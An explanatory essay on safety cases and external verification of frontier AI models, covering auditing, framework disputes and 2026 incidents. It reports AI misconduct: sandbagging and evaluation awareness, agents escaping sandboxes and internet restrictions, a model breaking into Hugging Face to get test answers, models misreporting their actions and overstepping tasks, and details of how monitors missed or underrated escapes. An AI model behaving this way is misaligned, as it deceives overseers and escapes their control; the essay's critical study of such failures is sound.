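# Developer good faith and external verification in the safety case for frontier AI models

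## What does it take to show that a frontier AI model is safe enough?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level at the time. Its developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Definitions vary slightly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no time limit and no threshold for size or computing power, and it also applies the term to agents and robots that run on the models. Under both definitions the frontier moves, so frontier models are the ones people have had the least time to study.

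Before a developer trains a frontier model further, lets its own staff use it or sells it to the public, someone has to decide that the risk is acceptable. The dangers include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their operators' control. The developer holds most of the evidence, so a regulator, customer or insurer can either take its word or find someone to check it.

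Developers make their case for safety in a few standard documents. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add protections. OpenAI, for instance, promises safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under that law and the EU's AI Act, including, for some risks, models that only the company's own staff use.

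A framework applies to every model a developer makes. For a particular model, the developer issues a system card at release, a short account of what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Some developers also publish risk reports, which are longer and set out their models' risks and the evidence about them. Someone can read all of these documents and still not learn why the model is safe enough. For example, a developer may state that its model scored below a threshold without explaining why a model below that threshold poses little danger. A safety case is meant to supply that explanation.

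### The safety case

In a safety case, a developer claims that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs the claim with evidence and an argument. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, and the evidence consists of test results, design records and expert opinions. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. People tend to skip this part, but a low score in a laboratory test means little until someone explains why it implies low danger outside the laboratory. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two conditions. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is persuasive, and the argument must be about outcomes, so showing that the developer followed best practice is not enough.

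*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, chemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant showing that a product followed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether following rules made manufacturers think hard about how their own systems could fail, and safety cases spread to aviation, defence and eventually self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Safety cases go wrong when someone writes one to justify a decision the company has already made, which engineers call "paper safety".

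Safety cases are new among AI developers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. On paper, the guidelines provide some checks. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague outside the authoring group writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, any senior leader reviewing it can veto the training run, and auditors are to get enough access to check the contents. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

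Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases so far have missed the point of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout its design, and test flights are one step among many. AI safety cases are mostly written at the end of development, and amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none. Writing a case before a training run, as OpenAI now proposes, partly addresses that complaint.

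A "security case" is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it covers danger from attack or misuse. Safety and security developed as separate fields, and the difference matters in practice because an attacker, unlike a worn valve, searches for the weakest point in a plant and will try again with a better method. Much of the concern about frontier models is about misuse, so many documents called safety cases are in substance security cases.

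### Checking, and good faith

Evaluation is any activity that measures what a model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. For example, an evaluator might give a model a hundred hacking puzzles and count how many it solves. Verification is narrower. It checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that a certain filter was running on a certain day. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines the developer, using both evaluation and verification, and states a conclusion.

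Every serious developer evaluates its own models. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether the safeguards work, and an internal group reviews both and advises the leadership on release. This is self-assessment, because everyone involved answers to OpenAI. An assessment is external when someone who does not answer to the company does the measuring or the checking. For example, Anthropic writes its own risk reports, and in 2026 METR published reviews of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and of a section on automated research in another report. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments rely on public information and the public product, which can limit what the assessors see.

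Relying on a developer's self-assessment means trusting the developer to be honest in what it reports, diligent in looking for problems, and right. Good faith covers only the first two. Suppose a model could solve 60 of those hundred puzzles if someone prompted it well. A dishonest developer measures 60 and publishes 20. A careless developer tries one prompt, gets 20 and publishes that. An honest and careful developer tries every technique known at the time, gets 20 and publishes that, and six months later someone else finds a way of prompting that yields 60. The system card shows 20 in all three cases, so nobody who has only the card can tell which of them happened.

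Lies, carelessness and honest mistakes call for different remedies. Access to the raw records would expose a lie, and an agreed standard of effort would catch carelessness. Neither helps much with an honest mistake, where the best hope is a different team with different ideas. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attribute the weakness of internal testing to both developers' limited ability to foresee risks and their incentives, and they grade audits partly by whether the auditor could rule out deception as well as error.

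### A worked example

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The shortened safety case below follows that template, using an imaginary model and made-up numbers.

The top claim is that the model, as available to the public through the developer's online service, cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the developer has to break it into smaller claims until it reaches some that a test can settle.

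The safety case begins by dividing attacks into familiar kinds and new kinds. No test exists for the new kinds, because nobody knows what to test for, so that branch of the case rests on the developer's promises to watch for such attacks after release, revise the case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak point, because a company has strong reasons not to pull its product from the market.

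For familiar attacks, the developer picks the easiest route to serious harm, reasoning that a model that fails on this route will also fail on harder ones. In this case, the attacker is a person with some technical skill but no security training, who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in the software behind a power grid. The developer can make "without expert help" testable by requiring that this person, even with the model, perform worse than a cybersecurity apprentice.

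Testers cannot attack a real grid, so they use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of characters. Graders only need to check whether the string is correct. The developer assembles 100 puzzles on finding flaws and 100 on exploiting them. It asks non-experts and apprentices to try them using only web search, and sets each pass mark ten points below the apprentices' score. Then it tests the model, both on its own and with non-experts using it.

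| Who attempts the puzzles | Finding flaws (of 100) | Exploiting flaws (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web search | 10 | 6 |
| Apprentices with web search | 40 | 35 |
| Pass mark (the model must stay below it) | 30 | 25 |
| Model alone, no safeguards | 14 | 21 |
| Non-experts with the model, no safeguards | 19 | 31 |
| Non-experts with the model, filter on | not needed | 9 |

The model passes the test on finding flaws. If the 100 puzzles are a random sample of all such puzzles, the margin of error on its score of 19 is about eight points either way, and even the top of that range is under 30. The developer can therefore argue that the model lacks this capability even without safeguards, which Goemans and colleagues call an inability argument.

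On exploiting flaws it fails, with 31 against a limit of 25. So the developer adds a filter, a second program that reads the conversation and blocks requests for working attacks, and runs the test again. The score drops to 9. For this half of the case the argument has changed to a control argument, that the model is not capable of this given the safeguards around it. (A developer can also concede the ability and argue that the model will reliably behave well, which goes by the name of a trustworthiness argument.)

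The safety case also needs evidence about elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do during a test. A bare model with a plain prompt will often do much worse than the same model with a web browser, a program that lets it work in many steps, and extra training on similar puzzles. The developer therefore records what it tried and shows that it continued until more effort stopped improving the results. It also has to address sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical in 2024, but according to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 tell staff to track whether a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour.

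Finally, the safety case applies only to the online service and would no longer hold if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter. It allows for perhaps a year of improvements in prompts and tools, which is one reason for the ten-point gap. After that, the developer has to write a new case.

Deciding whether all this adds up to "safe enough" takes a further judgement. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues require the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths to stay below one in ten million. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a number because there is no reliable way to turn puzzle scores into such a probability. That seems the more candid choice, though someone still has to define "unacceptable".

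Developers of the strongest models of 2026 cannot honestly argue that their models are unable to cause serious harm. *After Mythos*, a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found previously unknown flaws in major software and exploited some of them. OpenAI's models reached the company's own "Critical" level for cyber capability in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Safety cases for such models have to rely on safeguards and on the model's own conduct, which gives an outsider more to check.

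### Five points of trust

Even if a reader outside the company has the whole safety case, including the table, and finds no fault in the reasoning, they still take five things on trust.

1. The tested model is the one released. Developers often test a checkpoint, a saved version from one point in training. If training went on for three more weeks, the scores in the table belong to a different model.
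2. Elicitation was strong enough. The 19 might have been 45 with better tools. A hostile state may also own a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, which no developer could match. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks it compared.
3. The developer reported all the results. It may have run a third set of puzzles, on which the model did well, and left it out. Goemans and colleagues warn of a subtler version, in which commercial pressure steers testers towards tasks the model does badly on.
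4. The tested safeguards run in the live service. The score of 9 depends entirely on the filter. If the company loosens it after customers complain, or switches it off for large clients, the relevant score goes back towards 31.
5. The developer fixed the pass mark before it knew the results. Had it seen the 31 first, it could have set the limit at 35, level with the apprentices, and declared the model safe with no filter at all.

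Each proposal for outside checking removes some of these five points and leaves others. Some are much harder to remove than others. A developer can prove what the pass mark was by giving someone else a dated copy before testing starts, and a digital fingerprint of the model file can show whether the tested model and the released one match. Elicitation has no such simple check, because a truthful and hard-working developer can still fail to bring out everything the model can do. The only real check is for somebody else to try, with similar access and enough time.

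## Why should a model's safety not rest on its developer's diligence?

The case for outside checking usually comes down to a short argument.

1. The developer gains from a finding that its model is safe enough.
2. People outside the company cannot check that finding from public information.
3. Many of the people whom an unsafe model would harm have no contract with the developer.
4. Therefore the assurance should come from someone who does not share the developer's gain.

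The conclusion is compatible with developers testing their own models. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, an early statement of the argument, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) hold developers primarily responsible for safety and call their risk assessments a valuable resource, but object to policy decisions that rest "solely" on what developers report.

### The premises

Few people dispute that a developer gains from finding its own model safe. It makes money by releasing models, and a rival may release first while it spends another month testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that the company chasing capability, speed and market position also decides when its own systems are too risky to release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. Karpf (2026),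 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees and adds that Amodei's own company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Developers sometimes gain from alarming findings too, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one, but they still need to find the safeguards good enough before they can sell the model.

Published documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). There are good reasons for some omissions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the material could help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can test the public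 product instead, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, which reviewed the policies of seven companies, notes that many block certain requests and that a company can restrict a tester's account. Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become even less useful, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use.

This premise is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run whatever tests they like. But outsiders still can't see how the company trained the model or why it decided to release it.

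A bank that buys access to a model can ask for contractual guarantees, run a trial or choose another supplier, but a hospital that suffers an attack planned with the same model never had those options. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about this incident and similar ones at Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. That overstates the Hugging Face case, since Hugging Face's own security staff had noticed something. It fits the Anthropic cases better, because the company's models had broken into three outside companies and nobody detected this until Anthropic reviewed its records months later.

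Removing any one premise weakens the conclusion considerably. If outsiders could check the finding, the developer's gain would hardly matter, just as a mathematician's hope that a theorem is true hardly matters once others can read the proof. If an unsafe model could harm only its buyers, they could bargain for whatever assurance they thought worth paying for. And if the developer gained nothing from the answer, people might reasonably defer to it as the best-informed party. Frontier models usually have all three problems.

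### Honest people under pressure

These concerns apply even when a developer is honest, because a team can believe it has been careful while giving in to groupthink and deadline pressure. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but still asks whether the industry should police itself. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together, until failure becomes hard even to mention. They also describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that the company can meet a release date.

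The imaginary hacking test from the worked example shows how this can happen. A model passes if it solves fewer than 30 of 100 puzzles. Suppose its true rate across all such puzzles is 31%, so it should fail. On a single random set of 100, it will still pass by luck about 38% of the time. Suppose also that the team expected a pass. When a failing score comes in, they look for a fault in the test, find something plausible and run a fresh set of puzzles. A passing score prompts no such search. One repeat raises the model's chance of eventually passing to about 61%, and two raise it to about 76%. The team may sincerely think they were repairing a broken test. An outside team that doesn't care about the result has no reason to search harder for faults after a fail than after a pass.

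In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues considered that developers might lie, be careless or make honest mistakes. Tobacco companies misled the public for about fifty years, and AI developers face similar incentives. Developers may also have reasons to "put blinders on" rather than look for flaws. Even an earnest search would probably miss important flaws, because a language model has so many possible uses and behaviours.

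In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues developed the argument into a full proposal for auditing. They say outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. By then the idea had wide support among researchers, and during 2026 developers took it up as well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, with a government power to block release. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators as elements of a law. Support from Anthropic, which would have to submit to the checks, deserves some weight, although Amodei acknowledges that the company's advocacy of regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that suit itself.

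### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had gradually handed more of its certification work to manufacturers. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. Some Boeing employees represented the FAA's interests inside the company while Boeing paid their salaries. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. When technical experts objected, managers trying to keep to the schedule often overruled them. Anderljung and colleagues also blame the certification process, which Boeing and the FAA rushed because of competitors' delivery dates.

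The case supports the claim that good faith is not enough. Some of the people checking the aircraft saw problems and spoke up, but they worked for the company that wanted it certified. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

Commercial aviation in rich countries has an exceptional safety record, and much of the certification behind it was delegated, so we shouldn't conclude that delegation usually ends in disaster. The figure of 96% means little without the figures for aircraft that didn't crash. A more modest conclusion is that delegation becomes dangerous when commercial pressure is high and the regulator no longer understands the product well enough to notice problems.

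A developer's word is a weaker basis for trust in frontier AI than in aviation. The FAA had its own standards and chose how much of the checking to delegate, whereas AI developers mostly assess themselves against thresholds they wrote. An air crash is also obvious, while the Anthropic intrusions went unnoticed for months.

Outside checking is also less of a remedy for frontier AI models than for aircraft, which engineers know how to test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested. So although an independent inspector would have had a decent chance of finding the fault in the 737 MAX, an independent evaluator of a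 frontier model may well miss what the developer missed.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen is a harder case for supporters of outside checking, because regulators did test its cars. The company had designed them to meet emissions limits only during the test. Anderljung and colleagues use the case to warn against formulaic methods, and they want evaluators with a "searching attitude" who try to break the model in unannounced ways. A manufacturer that knows exactly what a test looks like can build a product that passes it and does something else the rest of the time, so an outside test doesn't help much if it is the same every time.

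An AI model could pass safety tests and then misbehave in real use without its developer having intended this. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, describes "evaluation awareness", in which a model distinguishes a test from real use and adapts, for instance by behaving more safely. This would make the developer's internal tests as misleading as anyone else's, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer external evaluators. It is a reason for all evaluators to look at more than the model's answers, and Apollo Research argues for white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal workings.

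Emissions are also much easier to check than a model's safety. An inspector can buy a suspect car and measure its exhaust on an ordinary road. Only the developer sees most of what a closed model does for its customers, and there is no agreed quantity to measure.

### The developer knows the system best

A developer's staff trained the model, know its quirks and have the best tools for getting it to perform. Freedman and Hadfield accept that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Amodei similarly worries that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, which can make regulation ineffective and burdensome.

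This is a good reason to keep internal testing, but not to let the developer be the only judge. Much of what the staff know can be written down, demonstrated or explained in an interview. Outsiders also know some things better than the staff do. For example, judging whether a model helps with biological weapons takes expertise in countering such weapons, which Anderljung and colleagues think may exist only in a few government bodies. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have already found problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed.

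But the objection has some force against outside testing as it usually works. An evaluator with two weeks and the same access as a customer will probably elicit less from the model than the people who built it, so a reassuring result may add very little evidence that the model is safe.

### The developer has the most to lose

Fear of causing a disaster that could ruin the company may make developers more careful, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Brundage and colleagues credit aviation's safety record partly to the fact that people won't fly on aircraft they think unsafe. Yet Boeing had as much to lose from a crash as any company could, and that didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

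There's also a problem with the arithmetic. Suppose that releasing a model a month early is worth $10 billion to its developer and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the world would be better off if the company waited. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, however. Its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and releasing early looks like a bargain. (The numbers are invented, but the gap appears whenever the possible damage is much larger than the company.)

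Developers' fear of ruin probably prevents a good deal of recklessness, but they still give too little weight to the very largest harms, which are the main reason for worrying about frontier models. Competition makes this worse, because the developer that cuts corners keeps the gain from reaching the market early, while the whole industry shares the loss of public trust. Brundage and colleagues give the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of one failure setting back everyone in an industry.

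### Outside checks cost time and risk leaks

The cost of external audits is a minor issue, because a company training frontier models can afford them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of one system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one lasting several months would cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight would cost several million dollars a year.

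Delay is the bigger drawback of external verification. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of external scrutiny before release, roughly what GPT-4 received. At the 2026 pace of development, a model might be out of date by the end of such a review. Voluntary checking also puts developers that accept the delay at a disadvantage to rivals that refuse it. Evaluators can save some time by starting during training, and a rule that applied to every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, but a thorough examination would still be slow.

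Leaks could do lasting damage, because a developer can't take back a stolen model, and details of training methods could help a rival or a hostile state. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

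Other industries handle similar risks with monitored computers, on-site reading rooms and contracts that make the auditor liable for a breach. The evaluator's tests also need protection, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues. If the developer can see the tests, it can train its next model to pass them, and outsiders then have less reason to believe the result. A sealed computing environment can hide the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

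So the risk of leaks is a reason to arrange outsiders' access carefully more than a reason to exclude them. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the secrets a company most wants to protect can be the evidence an evaluator needs to judge the risk, so some of the conflict will remain.

### Does checking only move the trust?

The most difficult objection is that, even if everything so far is correct, the public may have gained little from outside evaluation. An outside evaluator sees what the developer shows it, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that whoever controls access holds "de-facto veto power" over the scrutiny. The evaluator could also be careless, friendly or wrong. A sceptic could say that people used to have to trust only the developer and now have to trust the evaluator as well.

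This description is largely correct. Brundage and colleagues build it into their proposal by giving each audit an assurance level, a label for how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Assurance level | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's own statements, largely at face value |
| 2, moderate | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors |
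| 3, high | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | That nobody has a method of evasion, or a way to break the cryptography, unknown to the designers of the checks |

The reader always has to trust the company about something. At one end of the table, that includes nearly everything, even matters of judgement. Toward the other end, the reader trusts the company about less and less, and what remains is mostly fact. "Our model is safe enough" is an opinion that a company can hold sincerely and wrongly for years, whereas "These are all the training runs we did in March" is either true or false, and an employee who knows it is false can expose it. Auditors can also compare random samples of the logs with the company's public statements and count an unjustified refusal of access against it, as financial auditors do.

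It also matters who does the evaluating. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asks that evaluators not be owned or governed by developers, do no other significant business with them and accept no payment that depends on the findings. It also asks developers to bring in several organisations and let them report their disagreements. Many evaluators are not yet that independent. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes them as subordinates who depend on developers for access, and an evaluator that fears losing access has its own interests to protect.

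Suppose a developer overlooks or hides one serious problem in ten, and an independent evaluator would miss half of those. Then one in twenty gets past both. If the evaluator sees only files the developer selected, it will tend to miss the same problems, and the share that gets past both stays close to one in ten. But the public, having heard that an outsider reviewed the model, may believe it is one in twenty. In that case the review has made things worse by creating the "false sense of security" that Anderljung and colleagues warn about.

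OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research restricts what Apollo can publish from its conversations with OpenAI employees. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can therefore keep out of the report a damaging remark that Apollo can't establish independently, but readers can learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

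## How have developers' own safety assurances held up?

Some of developers' public safety promises are now old enough for outsiders to check. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, such as letting outside experts attack their models to find flaws and guarding unreleased models against theft. Nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for proof that it had kept its promises. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

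The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for catching insiders who might steal a model, and eleven companies offered no evidence about how they protected their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

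A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and a company might sensibly keep quiet about how it protects its models. In other places the scoring was generous. Companies that make no images or audio could get full marks for watermarking them, and Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is therefore closer to the share of promises for which the companies had published any evidence than to the share they kept.

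The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, looks at safety practices more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are opinions, and the reviewers chose their own weights. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than care in testing.

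Some of the index's factual findings are more useful than its grades. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained an independent review of its own safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to use by its own staff, and it said the testing finished after a period of broad internal use. Even these findings depend on the companies' candour, because the institute can't verify what they report and has to assume it is true.

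Both studies put roughly the same companies at the top. Those companies may well be more careful than the others, but both methods also reward publishing, so a careful company that publishes little would score much like a careless one.

### Disputes over the frameworks

Safety frameworks contain more specific promises, so it is easier to tell when a company has broken one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to these frameworks and possible violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the group's cases.

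The clearest example is xAI, which published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that coding models often act on their own, which arguably increases the risk of their escaping control. Even if xAI was right about the risk, a limit provides little assurance if the company can make an exception to it a week after publication.

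In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cyber capability. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intends. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. Even OpenAI's own reading doesn't help its case much. A company that can't tell whether a model has a dangerous ability has good reason to assume that it does, and OpenAI seems to have gone ahead as if it didn't.

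Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the existing evaluations covered Deep Think because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that further tests by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers from its documentation that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the spokesperson's first answer was false, but the evidence fits a misinformed spokesperson as well as it fits a dishonest company.

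The dispute about Anthropic concerns a deadline in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes its latest risk report. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days from when it "determines" that the model poses significant new risks. Staff began using Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published its discussion 42 days later, on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company probably broke the first rule, because several partner companies had been using the model for weeks by then. It is undecided on whether Anthropic broke the second, since the policy doesn't say when the company has to make its determination.

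The critic reads Anthropic's system card as implying that public deployment came with the announcement on 7 April. The critic's best guess at a defence is that Anthropic counts only the wider release, to more than 40 further organisations, as public. That distinction would be strained, but the policy never defined public deployment. Any lapse lasted only weeks, and the critic calls the question nitpicking except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist.

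Developers have also changed their own safety rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. Gallagher quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, saying that the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

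Karnofsky has a point that a strict rule a company enforces on itself gives its staff an incentive not to find problems, and that a looser rule might lead to more honest tests. But under a looser rule, the company would no longer have to stop when an honest test gave a bad result.

### When developers held back

Developers have also given up money or time for safety when nobody outside forced them to. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. The news came just before OpenAI's developer conference, a natural place to show off a new model.

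The finding is credible because a company has little to gain from inventing such a result. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will put safety before profit, because an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. The delay was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is better evidence. On 20 September an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The case had also assumed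 that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so. A safety case is supposed to make this kind of admission possible by setting out the assumptions that could turn out to be false. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

That was the second pause in two months. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rules that followed the first pause, in August. Automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should stop the run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

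Yet the new rules worked badly in September. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report, reports that the monitor caught the agent after about 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. OpenAI also found earlier escapes by the same general route, and its monitors had underrated the seriousness of some. In some cases, reviewers had taken an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for as a sign that it hadn't reached the internet.

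Earlier, in April, Anthropic restricted Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations, so that they could secure important software. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of software flaws, and some runs cost under $50. Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model for about two months, until it released Claude Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public in June. However, the critic of the missed deadline points out that the launch partners' software runs much of the internet, so it is dangerous to give them a model that might itself misbehave.

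### Incidents that developers found late

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two months later, on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

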